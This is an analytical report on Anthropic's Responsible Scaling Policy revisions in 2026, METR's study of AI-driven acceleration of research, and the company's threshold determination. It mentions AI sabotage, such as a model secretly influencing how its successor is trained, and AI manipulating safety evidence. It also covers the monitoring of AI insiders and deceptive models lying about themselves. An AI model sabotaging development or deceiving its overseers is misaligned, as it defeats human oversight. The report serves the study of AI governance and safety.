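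Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including a requirement that two people authorize access to them. It also began to limit how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so this limit would slow a thief down and give the company time to notice. For example, if the weights filled one terabyte and only one megabyte could leave each second (both figures are invented), copying them would take more than eleven days.

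Anthropic narrowed its security standard the same month. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main danger was that many people would get access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic changed the standard just as it first had to meet it.

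Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 is good evidence that the policy could make the company act on an unclear warning. It gives little evidence of whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause, because the safeguards were ready in time and the company could afford them.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

By February 2026 Anthropic had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. It wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

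Anthropic had similar trouble with the AI R&D-4 threshold. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but that it was getting harder to be confident about this and the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold.

When it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, a cautious company can still add safeguards, but it will find it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act too. An inconclusive finding is weak evidence for that purpose, and the company also found that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.

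Anthropic also concluded that it might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. A report by RAND, a research organization, describes a security level called SL5, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher ASLs to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine their purpose.

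Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was about collective action. If two companies have equally advanced models and one stops for a year to improve its security, the other will have the most advanced model, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the company that stopped will have less influence over what happens next. Anthropic argued that this could make the world less safe. It acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

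The argument holds if Anthropic does more good by staying among the leaders than harm by speeding up the race. Outsiders have little way to check this, and any leading company could say the same about itself.

### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and, separately, what the company thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic promises to promote the industry-wide measures but does not promise to adopt them on its own.

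Anthropic's own plan differs from its recommendation for the industry on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. For its own models, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon. For the industry, it recommends that even well-funded expert teams should be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model. This would probably require security at about RAND's SL4, one level below what RAND considers impossible today.

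The industry list calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. Earlier versions of the policy listed particular controls, which Anthropic found too rigid for future models. Developers can adapt an argument to new attacks and defenses, but an argument is harder to check. An auditor can check whether two people must authorize access to the weights, but careful auditors might disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks independent bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

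ASLs therefore have a smaller role. Anthropic still uses them to describe the protections on its existing models, but no longer to plan for future ones. The change has lasted, at least on paper, as version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still confines its notes on ASLs to an appendix.

The list of dangers changed as well. Anthropic added sabotage by an AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems, such as one that could secretly influence how the company trains its next model. This threshold depends partly on how people use a model, so the same model could cross it at one company but not at another. Anthropic also replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a new threshold for automated research, set at roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list, along with cyberattacks,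 which had never had a threshold but had been under special assessment. Omitting cyberattacks looks odd given how many software vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview found the same year.

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every public model and any internal model that poses significant extra risks, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Companies already publish a "system card" describing each new model. A Risk Report also requires Anthropic to assess the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic proceeds largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain that reasoning, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

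Anthropic had to get outside review only if a report covered a model that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams and the public version left out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewer would see a nearly complete copy and publish an assessment, ideally within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic didn't think any of its models required outside review, though it was already running trials of the process.

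### The dispute over the pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its serious competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. In the second case, it would wait until its protections were at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, when stopping would set Anthropic back most and the temptation to cut corners would be strongest.

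The change angered people who had taken the old promise literally. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees insisting that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thought admitting this openly was better than quietly breaking them later. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had reviewed an early draft. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he thought the change showed that Anthropic believed it had to enter "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with AI's abilities.

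Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had earlier written the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he expected some people to be upset. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

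He is right about version 2, which had a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. His "always" fits version 1.0 less well, since that version made an exception only for extreme emergencies and rejected other companies' models as an excuse. People who learned about the RSP in 2023 had good reason to think the promise was firmer than it later became.

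*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, is one of the most careful outside assessments. They wrote it for GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, but the views are their own. Their first reaction was rather negative. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They believed a real pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and doubted that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would get the same attention. They also worried that some of the other 11 companies with similar policies would weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

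They became more positive on closer reading. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and the footnote already made the promise conditional. Leaving the promise in place could even have done harm, because a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so immediately requires a very expensive safeguard or a halt. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to promises the company wouldn't keep.

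But Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain level. They argued that if the real problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that applies to everyone.

The case for honesty is persuasive for the highest standards, since a promise to do the impossible is worth little, but less so for safeguards that are difficult but achievable. Anthropic says its old policy, which required adequate safeguards before release, pushed it to develop its classifiers. The goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap are public, but the company can miss them without having to stop anything. Embarrassment may be enough to keep it on schedule, but it is a weaker incentive than being unable to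 sell the next model.

Anthropic has since made two changes that bear on these criticisms. Version 3.1, in April 2026, states explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which was already true and commits it to nothing. Version 3.2, later that month, is more substantial. Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic would be evaluating its own work. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and can approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

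## The automated research threshold and how it came to be judged met

The automated research threshold comes closest to powerful AI of all the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. It covers AI that could do the work of large, first-rate research teams, or dramatically speed them up, in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think its newest released model had met this threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it.

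For now, Anthropic looks only at AI research, because models are already good at it and progress is easier to assess there than in energy or robotics. The company also expects that if AI research sped up enough, the other dangers on its list, including new biological weapons, could follow very quickly.

### Replacing researchers or doubling the pace

Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost of employing them. This is a much higher bar than the retired AI R&D-4 threshold, which required only automating an entry-level researcher's job. The new threshold is close to the last step before powerful AI in Greenblatt's schedule, when AI does virtually all AI research and development.

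The company will also consider the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, even if its models can't replace the research staff. That requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The new rate is also double the fastest rate the company has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
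- Automation of research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The automated research threshold is based on how fast Anthropic's models improve, whereas "powerful AI" is defined by level of ability. AI that knows little biology and writes dull essays could meet the threshold if it helped Anthropic improve its models twice as fast as before.

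### From 9 to 81

A doubled rate of progress is easy to misread, because improvements in AI multiply rather than add. In the policy's example, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year, and better algorithms make each unit of it go three times as far. Together they are worth 3 × 3, or a 9-fold "effective scaleup". A second normal year multiplies the total by 9 again:

9 × 9 = 81

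A company that makes two years' progress in one has therefore scaled up 81-fold. Scaling up 18-fold in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

The same method works for other speeds. At 1.9 times the normal pace, a year's scaleup would be 9 raised to the power of 1.9:

9^1.9 ≈ 65

The 9 is only the policy's illustration, not a measurement of Anthropic's own progress.

Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, explains how much the two differ in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The policy's numbers can illustrate her argument. If computing power still only triples, an 81-fold gain in one year requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress at the usual threefold rate.

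They would also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labor and experiments matter equally, which in a standard economic model means progress grows with the square root of labor. Tripling algorithmic progress then takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, she estimates that AI would have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as fast to double overall progress. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the current figure may be around 10, though she calls this very uncertain.

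Such a speed-up would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Cotra argues that hiring could not have achieved it, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work in an hour as one person.

The same arithmetic implies that a large increase in researchers' output may speed up AI progress only slightly. In July 2026, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents had sped up its researchers. Every model he tried gave a factor above 2, assuming a line of code was still worth as much as before. By Cotra's method, doubling labor speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4. Because computing power contributes equally in the policy's example and grows no faster, overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast. The true effect may have been larger, since Kwa's factor of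 2 is a minimum.

### Revisions in April and July

Anthropic admits that the test "has proven difficult to operationalize" and has rewritten it twice since February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, required progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, added the comparison with the fastest sustained past rate. It also changed the condition that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration to "seems likely to".

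The new comparison matters when progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved a company's pace, but AI tools exactly make up the loss. The company is improving its models twice as fast as it would have without AI, so it could meet the April test, but it fails the July test because its pace is no faster than before.

Anthropic considered this case and decided that a constant or slowing overall rate of progress does not meet the threshold, however much AI contributes. Progress may continue at the same speed if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors, which then speed it up further.

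The ruling fits that purpose, but it leaves out a situation that should worry a safety team, in which AI could be doing most of a company's research while the pace looked normal. The staff might already be losing track of how their models were made. If the chip shortage then ended, AI's hidden contribution would suddenly show in the pace of research.

Both July changes also made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the changes took effect. The company may well have found the problem while working on that assessment. But it was redefining a standard just as it had to apply it, as it had done with the ASL-3 security rules in 2025.

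### The February report: a sound conclusion on weak evidence

Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy, in February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model automating research. METR reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate.

The report relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model. METR thought the survey covered too few people, offered too few answer choices and framed the questions badly. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

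If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there were no public reports that the model had automated an important field. The tests are better evidence than the lack of public reports, because a company that had automated its research might have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

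METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before fully automating it. This proved to be the most important criticism, because Anthropic later declared the threshold met on the basis of acceleration, when its models still couldn't replace its researchers.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an updated version of an earlier review, and it anticipates corrections that Anthropic planned to make to the report. METR recommends reading the original review, which assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

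### The August report: "not yet by a factor of 2"

By August Anthropic no longer doubted that AI was speeding up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. The 186-page second Risk Report, published on 14 August, rated the risk from automated research as low. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, found that Anthropic seemed noticeably less confident in the rating than before. The best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to measure further improvement.

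Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

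A rate of 1.97 is literally "not yet" 2, but in the policy's example it would mean a scaleup of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, a difference nobody could reliably measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that seems right.

Under the older versions of the policy, this kind of uncertainty counted against Anthropic, which had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Version 3.4 reverses the default for automated research, treating the threshold as met only if Anthropic determines that it has been. If Anthropic is unsure whether it has reached 2, it can truthfully report that it hasn't made that determination.

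METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The two organizations disagreed less about the causes. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it believed its models were a key reason the faster pace had continued into the summer.

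METR's review appeared almost three months after the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review since April, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so by the time the report came out. He thought it should at least request one next time.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's August review was part of a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on the same day, 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

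METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units of text that customers pay for when they use a model, and used them mostly to analyze data. It therefore probably relied to some extent on the company's models to study those same models. This isn't a serious problem yet, but it could become one as models get better at deception.

The researchers used the unreleased models' scores rather than trying out the models, and Brinsa reports that they didn't ask to try them. They dated each model from the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Release dates alone would give a misleading timeline, because an internal model may help build its successor for months before it is released, or without ever being released.

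The main measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before then. For example, if the score had risen 10 points a year before then and 19 points a year since (invented figures), the acceleration would be 1.9.

| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
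|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analyzing the AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

In the policy's example, the 95 percent interval alone would run from a 27-fold to about a 470-fold scaleup in a year. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficult the tasks are. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 better shows how little one can conclude from the index alone.

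The lower figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the pace has doubled. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would explain some of the apparent jump. It also suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would distort the comparison. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

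The newer unreleased models, however, make it much harder to believe that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for a recent Haiku model, to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, who had set out milestones for Anthropic's forecast in 2025, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

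METR also measured acceleration against the average rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while version 3.4 of the policy requires a doubling of the *fastest* sustained rate. If Anthropic once improved its models 20 percent faster than that average over three generations, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. But AI was already helping staff somewhat before October 2025, so progress without any AI might have been slower than METR's baseline, which would make the acceleration larger.

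The index is also limited because it measures performance on well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and because Anthropic's models are close to the top of many of its benchmarks. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary, but METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier real-world work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

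The policy doesn't count a doubling that comes mainly from extra staff or chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, rightly calls this estimate tentative.

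At a rate of 1.9, the extra progress is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80 percent of that is 0.72. If the contributions simply add up, AI alone would have produced a rate of about 1.7. The threshold could still be met, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls conducted through emoji reactions, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

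Cotra notes that this figure is surprisingly close to the speed-up of about 10 that she had calculated. But her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the match is less impressive than it looks. In the spring, METR had criticized Anthropic for relying on a survey, and that survey was better than these polls. Brinsa points out that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

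METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the policy's requirement that the trend seem likely to speed up further, but outsiders can't evaluate it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

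Cotra concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she stressed that this was her own opinion. The evidence supports a weaker version of her view. The best single estimate is that the pace has roughly doubled, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. But the public data are also compatible with a pace only 1.4 times as fast, which would fall well short of the threshold.

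### The redacted evidence

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Readers can see the benchmark index and the overall judgment, but much of the reasoning connecting them is missing. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and forecasts of how future models will perform.

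Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a reply quoted by Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason for them and added that the details were commercially sensitive.

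This is a reasonable argument for a company that worries about a race. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research twice as fast, publishing the method would make the race more dangerous. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead and spares it criticism, and nobody outside the company can judge whether a particular redaction was necessary. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

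Bot Mutiny reports other details that affect how far readers should trust the study. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access by criticizing a company's redactions, but it published the criticism anyway, which is a reason to trust it.

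### Two filings and a system card

Anthropic announced its decision about the threshold in the paperwork for its stock market listing. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to investors and can be sued if the description is misleading. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates from 26 October, and the company amended it twice in the next fifteen days.

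Zinner compares the three versions. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later. On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", and deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

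The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, seems to contradict this. Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It added that the model didn't seem close to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers.

Both statements can be true because the acceleration test doesn't depend on any single model. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The policy explicitly allows this, since Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing or expecting a doubled rate.

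Expectations are worth counting because, as Zinner explains, benchmark scores are lagging indicators. By the time a new model's scores show a faster trend, the research that produced the model is over, and work on its successor may be well under way. If Anthropic waited for several generations of scores to confirm that the pace of progress had doubled, its precautions could come a generation or two late. For the same reason, the Carnegie Endowment's primer recommends acting before a model reaches a dangerous ability.

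A forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The forecasts that METR saw are among the redacted evidence. Unless Anthropic publishes what it expected, readers cannot show that the November determination was wrong. The prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 has much the same problem, though it at least included a date.

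Commercial incentives don't clearly favour either answer. Investors might like to hear that a company's research is speeding up, and Anthropic was nine days away from selling them shares. But it was also admitting in a legal document that its use of AI might cause it to "lose visibility" into parts of its own development, and that people might find those parts difficult to understand and control. Anthropic could have advertised the determination with a prominent announcement, but Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

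Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund had argued that a company will hesitate to declare a threshold crossed if it must then pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. Anthropic's decision fits their argument. The company dropped the automatic pause in February, so declaring a threshold met required much less of it and was easier to do. By November, it was willing to declare its most serious threshold met based on expectations.

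### What Anthropic has to do next

The policy calls a model "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. Any Risk Report that covers such a model must be reviewed by outsiders if the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the report. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that it is. At least one outside reviewer must examine each part of the report, though Anthropic can divide the parts among several reviewers.

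The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone who works there. They assess the company's reasoning and whether its redactions are justified. Anthropic can withhold material from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not simply because the material is sensitive. This arrangement is stronger than an ordinary public report, although the public would still depend on the reviewers' judgment about anything they couldn't publish.

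It isn't clear whether the November determination triggers this duty. The policy applies the term "highly capable" to models, but Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold because of its overall pace and models it doesn't have yet. On a literal reading, none of its current models is highly capable, so no outside review is required. The policy's summary of what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold includes an outside review of its Risk Reports, but according to a footnote, the summary adds no commitments.

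Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. If Anthropic treats the threshold as met for only some purposes, it will have to explain why.

The company's other plans at this threshold are mostly about keeping control of its own research. It intends to pursue ambitious "moonshot" security research and to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans to examine Claude's tendencies systematically and to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined.

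Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding, and the company does not promise to meet them on its own. A developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use its AI to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into its models, deliberately or by accident. By then AI may have done much of the research behind the safety case, so Anthropic recommends considering whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

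Anthropic comes closest to such a promise in its commitments about competitors, which can require it to delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, the delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. Because this commitment also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", a determination based on future models could trigger it before any current model qualifies.

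The leading companies, including Anthropic, all have reasons to hide their best internal models, so Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that it is alone in the lead. The commitment could therefore go unused even when the company is ahead. Anthropic is still free to stop in other circumstances, and it delayed a training run at the end of November.

Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' protections if they can all make strong safety arguments. This promise works best when companies can inspect one another's arguments. A competitor that made the same promise would now struggle to apply it to Anthropic, because it would have to judge the company's risks without most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

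## How the general benchmark and the thresholds divide the work of safety planning

Anthropic uses the powerful AI benchmark mainly to decide what to begin early and to persuade governments, and it uses the thresholds to decide what protection a particular model needs. When the company decided in November 2026 that it had met its automated research threshold, the RSP already set out what it planned to do. By contrast, if powerful AI arrived, Anthropic would not have to announce it, and no safeguard would start as a result.

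### Side by side

| | Powerful AI | The RSP's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The overall ability of AI, whichever company builds it | A dangerous ability of Anthropic's own models, the access people give them, or the pace of AI research |
| Who judges | Nobody in particular | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve each Risk Report |
| What evidence counts | No agreed test; people point to famous proofs, long autonomous runs and similar feats | Tests on models, attempts to misuse them, internal data on the pace of research, and forecasts |
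| What follows | Nothing automatic | Particular safeguards and reports, sometimes an outside review, and a delay only in a few competitive situations |

Anthropic's forecast would come true if any company built powerful AI. If OpenAI did so first, Anthropic might not have to add any safeguards to its own models. OpenAI's safeguards could affect Anthropic's obligations more than the model itself would. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic has to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better than its own and would cost no more to put in place. Anthropic doesn't have to stop development while it catches up.

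### Where the two come apart

A model can cross a weapons threshold long before it counts as powerful AI, and this appears to have happened already. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of safety goals that the RSP requires, Anthropic (2026) describes the most powerful models it had in February as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Four months later, Amodei still thought powerful AI was a year or two away. If Anthropic had tied its ASL-3 protections to powerful AI, they would probably not yet be in effect.

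The threshold for new kinds of weapons is closer to the benchmark. Anthropic reworded this threshold in May 2026, and it now covers AI that can replace the scarce experts such a weapon requires. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, but would normally also have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that can take the specialist's place has something like a Nobel laureate's ability in one narrow field. Powerful AI would very probably cross this threshold, since biology is one of the fields in Anthropic's definition, although understanding biology that well doesn't guarantee a specialist's practical know-how. A model that crosses the threshold wouldn't necessarily meet the benchmark, because it could match the specialist and still be poor at other fields, such as mathematics.

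Powerful AI would very likely cross the automated research threshold too. Anthropic's researchers work mostly through computers, and the benchmark describes AI that can use the same digital tools, work alone for weeks and do computer science at the level of a Nobel laureate.

The most likely exception is cost, because the RSP counts AI as a replacement for the research staff only if it costs no more than five times as much. For example, a researcher might cost $1 million a year and the AI to replace her $20 million (both figures are invented). That AI could have every property in the letter to OSTP, which doesn't mention price, and still fail the replacement test. It would then meet the threshold only if it doubled the pace of progress.

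Research can also speed up without Nobel-level ability in most fields. Anthropic's November determination is close to a real example of this, because the company made it without declaring that powerful AI had arrived.

Whether a model crosses the sabotage threshold depends as much on its access as on its ability. A model with only moderate autonomy could cross it by writing most of a company's code and working inside the company's most sensitive systems. Powerful AI would not cross it if it ran on an isolated computer and had nothing important to do.

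Developing powerful AI would therefore be strong evidence that Anthropic had crossed most of its thresholds, but crossing one threshold is only weak evidence that it has developed powerful AI.

### The term in Anthropic's safety documents

No commitment in the RSP depends on the powerful AI benchmark, and Version 3.4 never uses the term. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect two months after the letter to OSTP, but its thresholds and testing rules don't mention powerful AI. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) doesn't mention it either.

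In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) discussed the danger of possessing "a powerful AI model" and hoped that its safety levels could one day cover "extremely powerful AI". It was using these words in their ordinary sense, more than a year before Amodei defined "powerful AI".

The benchmark and its date affect safety work outside the RSP. They appear in Amodei's plans for interpretability research and, briefly, in the Roadmap.

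### Amodei's interpretability goal for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay about understanding what happens inside AI models. Developers train a model rather than program it, so they get billions of numbers without an explanation of how those numbers produce an answer. This makes it hard to tell whether a model is deceiving people, since a deceptive model could also lie when asked about it.

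Early researchers found single artificial neurons that represented recognizable things, such as a car. But most neurons in language models help represent many unrelated concepts. Anthropic and others addressed this with sparse autoencoders, which find combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

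Researchers can also strengthen a feature and watch what changes. When they did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. More recently, they began to trace how features activate one another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which helps activate the one for Austin.

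Amodei wanted to turn interpretability into a medical scan for AI. In one trial, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He announced that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

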